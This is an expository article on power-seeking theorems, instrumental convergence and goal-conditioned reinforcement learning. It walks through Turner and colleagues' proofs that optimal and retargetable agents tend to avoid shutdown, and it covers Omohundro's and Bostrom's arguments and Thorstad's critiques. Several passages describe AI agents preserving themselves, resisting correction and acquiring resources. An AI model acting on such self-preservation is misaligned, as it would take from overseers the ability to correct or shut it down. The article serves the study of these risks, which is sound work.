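# Power-seeking theorems and goal-conditioned agents

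## Goal-conditioned agents and instrumental convergence

A goal-conditioned agent is an AI system that takes its goal as an input. For example, a user can have a robot arm push a box to any spot on a table by changing the target coordinates, without retraining the network. Such agents give concrete form to an older question about AI risk, which is whether an agent that can be given many goals will seek power under most of them.

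Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A running machine has more of it than one that is switched off, and a machine with money or spare computing time usually has more than one without. The worry is that an agent might keep power and resources against the wishes of the people in charge of it, almost regardless of its task. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalises part of this worry. It defines a measure called POWER, the average, over many possible goals, of how well an ideal agent could do from a given situation. It also proves that in many environments where shutdown is possible, staying on and keeping options open is optimal for most goals. These theorems count the goals that an agent might have had. With a goal-conditioned agent, we can instead count the goals that one trained system will actually accept,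 and it isn't obvious that the two counts agree.

### States, actions and rewards

The theorems and the training methods both use the mathematical framework of a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on anything before the current state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and these numbers are used to score the agent's choices.

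Suppose a delivery robot starts at its dock, where it can either power down, which puts it in the state Off, or drive into a hall. Off is a terminal state, meaning that every action taken there leads back to it. From the hall, the robot can stay put or go to a lab or a storeroom, and from either room it can stay or return to the hall.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and the total is the return:

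$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected return. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in the lab and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can reach the lab on its second step and stay, for a return of $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$, while powering down earns nothing. If Off gives a reward of 0.8 per step, powering down returns only 7.2, even though the robot reaches Off one step sooner than the lab, so driving to the lab is still optimal. If Off gives 0.95, powering down is optimal, with a return of 8.55. A lower discount factor can have the same effect. With Off at 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.5$, powering down returns 0.8 and the lab only 0.5. Whether an optimal robot powers down therefore depends on the reward function, the discount factor and the floor plan.

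### Training one policy on many goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on a single reward function. The goal-conditioned version uses a whole family of reward functions $r_g$, one for each goal $g$, and a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ that reads the goal beside the state. A round of training goes like this:

1. The training program draws a goal and a starting state at random from some distribution.
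2. The policy reads the state and the goal and picks an action. The environment moves to its next state, and this repeats until the attempt (the "episode") ends. The goal stays fixed throughout.
3. The program scores each step against that goal, for instance with 0 where the state satisfies it and −1 where it doesn't.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better scores under $g$ become more likely when $g$ is the input.

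Suppose the delivery robot accepts four goals: be in the hall, the lab, the storeroom or Off. A perfectly trained policy drives out under the first three and powers down under the fourth, so the answer to the opening question is yes for three of the four goals. That result depends heavily on which goals are listed. If someone added five different ways of being off, most goals would require powering down, even though the robot itself had not changed.

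*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) gave the idea that one network could serve many goals its modern form. A value function gives the expected return from each state. Earlier systems had learned a separate value function for each goal, but Schaul and colleagues trained a single function $V(s, g)$ over both states and goals. In one design, a sub-network turns the state into a list of numbers, a second sub-network (a goal encoder) does the same for the goal, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the lists to estimate the value. This generalised to new goals. In a maze of four rooms, they trained only on goals in three rooms, and the resulting policy could still reach goals in the fourth.

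In a result more relevant to power, Schaul and colleagues laid out the values as a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found that a few underlying factors reproduced it well enough for near-optimal behaviour. In the four-room maze, one of three factors appeared to separate the insides of rooms from their corners. Turner and colleagues take such regularities to suggest that some states are valuable under many different reward functions. The evidence is modest, since the middle of a room is closer to most destinations than a corner is, and being well placed in a maze is very different from resisting shutdown.

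Step 3 is difficult in practice because an untrained policy almost never reaches its goal, so almost every attempt gets the same low score and the learning algorithm can't tell which actions were better. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by storing each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state. For example, a shot that misses the net on the right would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The substitution is valid because the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the world responds to them.

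Their simplest test used a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. A standard algorithm could solve this for rows of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelling solved it for rows of up to 50. The method also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and the learned policies worked on a physical arm. It is still in use. In the general form given in *GCHR* (2025), the program can relabel any step with a goal that the same attempt reached later.

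Relabelling can train an agent to shut down on command. If the delivery robot sets out for the lab and powers down by mistake, the relabelled record is a successful example of reaching Off, and the network learns from it as it would from reaching any other destination. This works only if the goal space includes Off, and often it doesn't. In the arm experiments, a goal was a target position for a box or a puck, so nobody could have asked the arm to switch itself off. Engineers settle much of the "most goals" question when they decide what a goal can describe, probably without thinking of it that way.

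Current systems keep this structure but use much larger networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. They used up to 1,024 layers, where 2 to 5 had been typical, and performance improved by factors of 2 to 50. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself at the target, while one with 256 layers learned to vault a wall in its way.

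The follow-up, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), takes its name from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, rather than self-preservation. Here the waiting time is how long the agent takes to reach its goal. An earlier version of the method trained agents to minimize that time, so the humanoid lunged at the target and fell over on arrival. The new version trains the agent to satisfy the goal for several steps in a row. On long-horizon locomotion tasks that demand stability, it did 2 to 8 times better than the very deep networks of Wang and colleagues.

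Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues use two scores. The success rate records whether the agent reached the goal at least once, and goal occupancy counts the steps it spent there. The choice of score matters for power-seeking, because two agents that accept the same goals can have different reasons to stay operational. If an agent is scored on success rate, it has no use for a working body once it has reached the goal, and falling over afterwards does not lower its score, whereas goal occupancy gives it a reason to stay functional at every step until the episode ends.

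### Instructions as goals

A language model can also be a goal-conditioned agent. In the usual arrangement, which Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and returns the results to the model. The instruction plays the role of $g$, and the state is roughly the model's context, such as earlier messages and tool outputs. With a different instruction, the same network books a flight instead of fixing a bug.

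The similarity is in form, and it breaks down at step 3. A line of code can check whether a robot is in the lab, but nobody has written down an $r_g$ for "sort out my inbox", and the model pursues whatever its training happened to attach to those words. On the other hand, the goal space is enormous and includes "stop what you're doing and shut down".

### Why different goals might call for the same means

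The idea that agents with different goals will converge on similar means predates these systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example, from the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. If it were turned off, it could play no more chess, which is about the worst outcome by its own scoring, so it will act to prevent this. It will also try to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal, including chess.

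Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, resources, better technology, better reasoning, and goal-content integrity, which means protecting one's present goal from change. Tarsney suggests that most or all such candidates are forms of power, since an agent that is dead or has no resources can do little to achieve any goal.

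Bostrom stated the conditions for his arguments more carefully than many later retellings do. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, and it gives them a reason to protect whatever will carry on the work. For software that can copy itself, that needn't be any particular copy. Resources are worth acquiring only if the agent has the technology to use them and can get them without too much effort, and rivals complicate these arguments. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Hardly anyone feels a drive to file a tax return, for example, but people file because failing to do so would get in the way of many of their goals.

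### Helping with a goal and pursuing it

Bostrom's sentence uses the word "implying" to connect two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things, including power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that the second claim doesn't specify how much power an agent would pursue, since wanting a monthly salary and wanting to rule the world are both forms of pursuing power.

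Money from a bank robbery would help with one of Thorstad's goals, but his behaviour depends on all of them together. In a Markov decision process, a reward function that included everything he values would give robbery a low return, so the optimal policy wouldn't rob. Someone might raise this as an objection to the bank example, but it supports the example's point. The same point holds for the delivery robot, where morality plays no part. When Off has a reward of 0.95, the optimal robot powers down, even though driving out leads to three places and powering down leads to only one.

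The gap between the two claims varies from one goal-conditioned agent to another. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm with a reward that depended only on the position of an object. The reward did not penalize side effects, so an optimal policy for such a reward would do whatever best achieves the goal. A language model that receives an instruction has already had a great deal of other training, including some on what to refuse. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model's answer was no. This illustrates the gap, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent with tools and a long task would do.

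Inferring that an agent will pursue something because it helps achieve the agent's goal also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for that goal. A trained network only approximates such a policy. It may miss a useful means that an optimal policy would take, or it may have learned a behavior that serves no goal. Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left extending them to learned policies for future work.

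## Why most reward functions favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process without a reward function. They fix the states, the actions and the transition rule, let the rewards vary, and ask which actions are optimal for most of them. Their running example has eight states. From a starting state $\star$, the agent has three moves:

- It can shut down, which takes it to the terminal state $\varnothing$.
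- It can go left, into a room with an entrance and two further states, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. It can stay in $\ell_1$ for as long as it likes, but from $\ell_2$ it must step back to $\ell_1$.
- It can go right, into a room with an entrance and the states $r_1$ and $r_2$. It can stay in either of these or move between them.

The agent can't undo any of these moves. Intuitively, the right room offers the most and shutdown the least.

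### Visit distributions

To compare the rooms without mentioning rewards, we need a description of what each policy does. The visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is a list with one number for each state, namely the discounted number of times that the agent will be there:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ has a 1 for the state that the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stays in $\ell_1$ forever makes $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ discounted visits to it. An agent that starts in $\ell_1$ and alternates between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ makes about 5.26 discounted visits to $\ell_1$ and 4.74 to $\ell_2$. The total is always $1/(1-\gamma)$, so policies differ only in how they distribute visits among states. A policy's return is the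 sum, over all states, of the state's discounted visits times its reward.

The set $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains every visit distribution that the agent can produce from $s$ with a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. There is one such distribution from $\varnothing$, two from $\ell_1$ (staying and alternating), and three from $r_1$, where the agent can also move to $r_2$ and stay there. Alternating in the right room is never strictly best, because the agent does at least as well by staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such a distribution dominated and can leave it out of their results. Alternating in the left room is not dominated, because it is the only way to keep visiting $\ell_2$.

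### POWER

Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can get from $s$ under the reward function $R$. Averaging this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions measures how well placed the agent is before we know its goal. POWER is this average with two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

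The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects it for starting in $s$, whatever it does next, and POWER shouldn't include reward that the agent doesn't control. The remaining rewards have weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and this sum grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The factor in front is the inverse of this sum, so it turns the total into a weighted average of reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

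Now give every state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. At $\varnothing$ the agent receives $R(\varnothing)$ at every later step, so its POWER is the expected value of one uniform draw, which is 1/2. At $r_1$ an optimal policy goes to whichever of $r_1$ and $r_2$ has the higher reward and stays there, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two draws. The maximum is below $x$ only if both draws are, which has probability $x^2$. Its density is therefore $2x$, and its mean is

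$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\frac{2}{3}.$$

With $n$ such states to choose from, the same calculation gives $n/(n+1)$.

The left room falls in between. Starting from $\ell_1$, the agent can be in the better of the two states on every odd step, but it has to be in $\ell_1$ on every even step. An odd step is worth 2/3 on average and an even step 1/2, and each even step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the odd step before it. The POWER of $\ell_1$ is therefore $\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

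In deterministic environments, an older and simpler measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary. Empowerment can also give two situations the same score even though only one lets the agent choose its earlier and later outcomes independently.

An action seeks POWER, relative to another action, if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory, Turner imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Whether the clown gained power is a badly posed question, but stealing the money sought POWER and burning it gave POWER up. Optimal agents usually end up using their POWER to earn reward rather than hoarding it forever, much as people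 save money in order to buy things. POWER is also not the same as power over people. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek POWER in order to drink green tea or save the whales.

### What "most" means

The values 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 at $\varnothing$ and 0 elsewhere, then $\varnothing$ has the highest POWER. A claim about reward functions in general therefore needs another way of counting.

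Turner and colleagues count reward functions by rearranging rewards among states. A permutation $\phi$ of the states turns $R$ into the reward function $\phi\cdot R$, which gives the state $\phi(s)$ the reward that $R$ gave to $s$. The orbit of $R$ is the set of all its rearrangements. For example, a reward function with a 1 in one state and a 0 in the other seven has an orbit of eight members, one for each place where the 1 could go. Shutting down is better than going right for one of them, and going right is better for the three that put the 1 in the right-hand room. The other four favour neither move.

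Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. Then $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour $f_1$ as favour $f_2$:

$$\left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}\right| \quad\text{for all } R$$

The definition compares how many reward functions in an orbit favour each option, leaving out those that are indifferent. "Most" overstates this condition, because a tie satisfies it. In the orbit of eight, three reward functions favour left, three favour right, and two are indifferent. But the inequality has to hold in every orbit, so the result can't reverse in any of them. The definition also applies to distributions over reward functions, which we can permute in the same way. A single known reward function is a special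 case.

The relation compares only two things at a time. Most reward functions give the right room at least as much POWER as the left, and most give the left room at least as much as shutdown. These two majorities may contain different reward functions, so it doesn't follow that most reward functions rank all three in that order.

### Why the larger region can't lose the vote

Let $\phi$ swap the two entrances with each other, $\ell_1$ with $r_1$, and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$. This relabelling turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right, so the right room contains a copy of the left. Applying $\phi$ twice restores the original labels, as the definition of a copy requires.

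Write $V_{\text{left}}(R)$ and $V_{\text{right}}(R)$ for the best returns after going left and right. Suppose that $R$ votes for left, so that $V_{\text{left}}(R)>V_{\text{right}}(R)$. Then:

$$V_{\text{left}}(\phi\cdot R)\;\leq\; V_{\text{right}}(R)\;<\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;\leq\; V_{\text{right}}(\phi\cdot R)$$

The inequality on the far right holds because, after the swap, the agent can copy its best plan for the left room in the right room and earn the same return. The inequality on the far left holds because anything the agent can do on the left after the swap, it could already do on the right before the swap. So $\phi$ turns every vote for left into a vote for right. Swapping back recovers the original, so $\phi$ also turns different votes for left into different votes for right. Right therefore gets at least as many votes as left in every orbit.

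The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the right room has an option that the copy lacks. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose $r_2$ has a reward of 1, $\ell_1$ has 0.9 and everything else has 0. The agent goes right and stays in $r_2$. After the swap, the 1 is at $\ell_2$ and the 0.9 at $r_1$. The agent could now collect the 1 only on every other step, so it still does better by going right and collecting 0.9 on every step.

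Proposition 6.9 generalises this argument to other environments. Let $\mathcal{F}_a$ be the set of visit distributions possible from $s$ if the agent takes action $a$ there, and let $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ be the probability that $a$ is optimal in $s$ for a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{F}_a$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{a'}$, two results hold for every discount factor from 0 to 1.

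- Action $a$ tends to seek more POWER than $a'$, provided that the agent can't return to $s$ after $a'$. With $s_a$ for the state that follows $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\geq_{\text{most}}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]$$

- Action $a$ tends to be optimal over $a'$, provided that $a$ and $a'$ (or equivalent actions) are the only ways from $s$ into the regions that they open up:

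$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\geq_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma)$$

If $a$ also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse relations fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The delivery robot from earlier is a simple case. Powering down means staying in Off forever, while driving out lets the robot stay in the hall forever. Swapping Off with the hall turns the first outcome into the second. At $\gamma = 0.9$, powering down was optimal for the reward function that gives 1 in the lab, 0.95 in Off and 0 everywhere else. That function's orbit has 20 members. Driving out is optimal for 13 of them and powering down for 7, including the original. Turner and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning applies to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase permanently closes off options, so optimal policies will tend not to break it straight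 away.

### Long-run options and shutdown

Copies of whole sets of visit distributions are hard to find, because every step along the way has to match. The other main results avoid this by setting $\gamma = 1$, which means scoring a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited future. All that matters then is the share of time that the agent eventually spends in each state, which is the policy's recurrent state distribution:

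$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s}=\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

From $\star$ there are six of these. The agent can end up staying in $\varnothing$, $\ell_1$, $r_1$ or $r_2$, or alternating between states in either room. $\text{RSD}(s)$ denotes the full set from $s$.

Theorem 6.13 compares two subsets of $\text{RSD}(s)$, say $A$ and $B$. Suppose that $A$ contains a copy of $B$, and that no distribution in either subset shares a state with any non-dominated distribution outside them. Then policies with the highest average reward tend to end up in $A$ rather than $B$:

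$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(A,\text{average})\geq_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(B,\text{average})$$

The reverse fails if $A$ has a non-dominated member beyond the copy. Regular environments often meet these conditions. If a building has three rooms with the same layout, and one door leads permanently to two of them while another leads to the third, most reward functions favour the first door.

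Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single resting place $x$. If there is at least one other state where the agent can stay forever, swapping it with $x$ gives:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average})\geq_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average})$$

Agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. If there are at least three such states, the reverse claim, that agents tend to end up in a particular one, is false.

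The agent may still pass through $x$, as a robot can idle in the middle of a room and then move on. But a terminal state has no exit, so an agent that ends up anywhere else never entered it. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent could stay somewhere else forever, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. Touching a ghost leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while staying alive leaves thousands of other cycles within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources.

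The proportion of reward functions that favour keeping options open can be much larger than half. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent's only long-run options are to stay in one of $N$ states, including shutdown. Shutdown is then the best option with probability $1/N$. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a position in noughts and crosses where every move but one ends the game, and that one leaves five further outcomes open. If the agent cares enough about the future, the move that continues the game is best for 50% of goals, and each of the others is best for 10%.

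### Limits of the theorems

An optimal agent doesn't necessarily seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going north leads to three final options and going north-east leads to only two of those three. With uniform rewards and $\gamma = 1$, north has the higher POWER, at 3/4 against 2/3. But north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the best option is the one that north-east can't reach. *From single choice to successive choices*, a commentary on the theory, adds that the results cover a single choice rather than a series.

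The theorems also require a finite, fully observable environment and relabellings that match exactly. A small change to the environment can break the last condition. For example, a running machine might have a small chance at every step of breaking down permanently, which puts it in the same terminal state as shutdown. Every policy then eventually reaches that state, the agent can't stay in any other state permanently, and Corollary 6.14 no longer applies. The agent still has an incentive to keep running, since with $\gamma$ below 1 it can earn a lot before it breaks down. But proving this would require a theorem about approximate copies, which Turner and colleagues leave to future work.

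Thorstad's objection concerns how the environment divides the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which every state leads to every other and none leads out. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. Either this is an easy cure for power-seeking, or a sophisticated agent would value all those states alike, and then it matters little that shutdown is only one state. An agent with a real task, such as delivering parcels, would surely value them alike, since none of them helps with the task. The theorem remains true in Dreamland, but nobody would give an agent most of the goals it counts there.

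This difficulty comes from counting every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They caution that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about design that the theorems don't establish. Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, the 13 reward functions that favour driving out don't make a delivery robot with one of the other 7 any less willing to power down.

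Finally, the theorems concern optimal policies, and POWER itself assumes that the agent can find one. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) nevertheless argued from the theory that a very intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with ours. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's complaint was that the post misrepresents the role of reward in reinforcement learning. During training, rewards determine how the algorithm adjusts the network, and the resulting network need not optimise those rewards.

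## Retargetability as a replacement for optimality

The proof about the two rooms swaps the rewards between them and relies on the agent's choice moving with the rewards. An optimal agent's choice moves this way, as do those of many agents that are far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its goal can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, and prove that this property is enough to produce a tendency like the one in the earlier theorems.

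### Three endings for Pac-Man

Their first example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Let $A$ be the set that contains only death, and let $B$ contain the cherry and the apple. A utility function gives each ending a number, and for now the agent picks the ending with the highest number. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can go to the three endings in six ways:

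| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

These six utility functions form one orbit. Pac-Man dies under two of them and survives under four. Each function under which he dies has two variants under which he survives, one made by swapping the utilities of death and the cherry and the other by swapping those of death and the apple. Turner and Tadepalli count survival as power-seeking here because a dead Pac-Man has no options left.

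### Simple and n-fold retargetability

To generalise the example, we replace the utility function with a goal parameter $\theta$, which can be anything that has parts to permute, such as a list of rewards. The set of allowed parameters is $\Theta$. For each $\theta$, the numbers $f(A\mid\theta)$ and $f(B\mid\theta)$ measure how strongly the procedure favours each set. Usually they are its probabilities of picking an outcome from $A$ and from $B$.

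A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

In Pac-Man, swapping death with the cherry does this. The definition assumes that $\Theta$ contains every permutation of each of its members.

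For n-fold retargetability, each orbit needs $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

1. Every one of the permutations moves the choice, so that $f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta)$.
2. Every permuted parameter $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ belongs to $\Theta$.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points. If $\theta'$ also favours $A$ and $i\neq j$, then $\phi_i\cdot\theta\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$.

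Condition 2 matters when designers restrict the goals. If every allowed utility function assigned death a utility of 10 and each fruit less, both swaps would produce utility functions outside $\Theta$, so the maximiser would not be retargetable.

Condition 3 requires each $\theta$ to have $n$ distinct variants that favour $B$, and different parameters must not share these variants. Turner and Tadepalli construct a function that fails the second requirement. In Pac-Man terms, it describes an agent that dies when the utilities of death, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) or (5, 0, 10), and survives under the other three arrangements. Each fatal arrangement has two swaps that lead to survival, but the six swaps produce only three different arrangements. The surviving arrangements therefore equal the fatal ones in number instead of outnumbering them two to one.

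### The counting proof

Theorem 3.6 states that if $f$ is n-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$:

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\;\geq\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|$$

Both sets contain only members of the orbit that belong to $\Theta$. The proof is short:

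1. Pick an orbit. Let $S_A$ be the set of its parameters that favour $A$, and $S_B$ the set of those that favour $B$. Suppose $S_A$ has $m$ members. This number is finite, since a finite list has finitely many permutations.
2. Apply $\phi_1$ to every member of $S_A$. We can undo a permutation, so it never sends two different parameters to the same place. The result is $m$ different parameters.
3. All $m$ are in the same orbit as before, since permuting a parameter never leaves its orbit. By conditions 1 and 2, they all favour $B$ and belong to $\Theta$, so they all lie in $S_B$.
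4. The same is true of $\phi_2,\dots,\phi_n$. This gives $n$ groups of $m$ parameters, all inside $S_B$, and by condition 3 no two groups overlap.
5. $S_B$ therefore has at least $nm$ members.

In the Pac-Man table, $m$ and $n$ are both 2, and $S_B$ has four members. Simple retargetability is the case $n=1$, where condition 3 holds vacuously. The theorem also implies that at most $1/(n+1)$ of any orbit strictly favours $A$.

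This proof doesn't refer to states, discount factors or optimal policies, so the theorem doesn't require a finite or fully observable environment. The hard part is now to show that a given system meets the three conditions.

Comparing options by which one scores higher under most goals doesn't guarantee a ranking, because the comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three goals form an orbit, and a procedure gives options X, Y and Z the scores 1, 3 and 2 under the first goal, 2, 1 and 3 under the second, and 3, 2 and 1 under the third. Then X scores higher than Y under two of the three goals, Y scores higher than Z under two, and Z scores higher than X under two.

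### Which procedures qualify

The maximiser in the table is 2-fold retargetable. Swapping death with the cherry always makes the cherry the best ending, and swapping death with the apple always makes the apple the best, so the two swaps can't produce the same utility function.

Another of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures uses no utilities. It reads a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the outcome, so the procedure is 5-fold retargetable, although Pac-Man has only two ways to survive. The five-to-one ratio comes from how someone labelled the inputs. If 1 meant survival and the other five numbers meant death, the same theorem would imply a tendency to die.

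The random chooser ignores its parameter and picks each ending with probability 1/3. Survival then has probability 2/3 under every parameter, so no parameter favours death and all three conditions hold vacuously. A procedure that always picks the cherry qualifies for the same reason. The technical definition of retargetability therefore includes procedures whose behaviour doesn't depend on the parameter. The "stubborn" chooser, which always picks death, does not qualify, because every parameter favours $A$ and no permutation changes that.

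Theorem A.13, a more general result, covers most of the interesting cases. It applies to any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, so two outcomes that swap utilities also swap their chances of being chosen. If $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and the permutations that produce them leave the full set of options unchanged, then at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit favour $B$.

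Retargetable agents include those that sample a few options at random and take the best, as well as satisficers and quantilizers, which settle for options that are good enough. They also include Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose an option with utility $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$. At $T=1$, such an agent picks the ending with utility 10 about 99.3% of the time, so it favours survival in the same four rows as the maximiser. Even an agent that minimises $u$, which is the same as maximising $-u$, tends to survive, since death has the lowest utility in only two of the six rows.

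### Three-quarters of each orbit

Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of every orbit in their eight-state environment, when the agent maximises its average reward. They conjectured that a larger set of options would give a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this conjecture and raised the bound for that environment to three-quarters.

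If a reward function makes ending up in the shutdown state $\varnothing$ strictly best, then swapping the reward of $\varnothing$ with that of $\ell_1$, $r_1$ or $r_2$, the other states where the agent can stay forever, makes staying in that other state better than shutting down. The option set therefore contains three copies of shutdown, and at least three times as many reward functions in each orbit strictly favour avoiding $\varnothing$ as strictly favour ending up there.

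The orbit with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven provides a check. Shutdown is strictly best for one member, where the 1 is in $\varnothing$. Avoiding shutdown is strictly best for four, including the one with the 1 in $\ell_2$, where the agent can collect it on every other step. In the remaining three, the 1 is in the starting state or an entrance, which the agent can't keep revisiting, so every option has an average reward of zero. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for seven of the eight.

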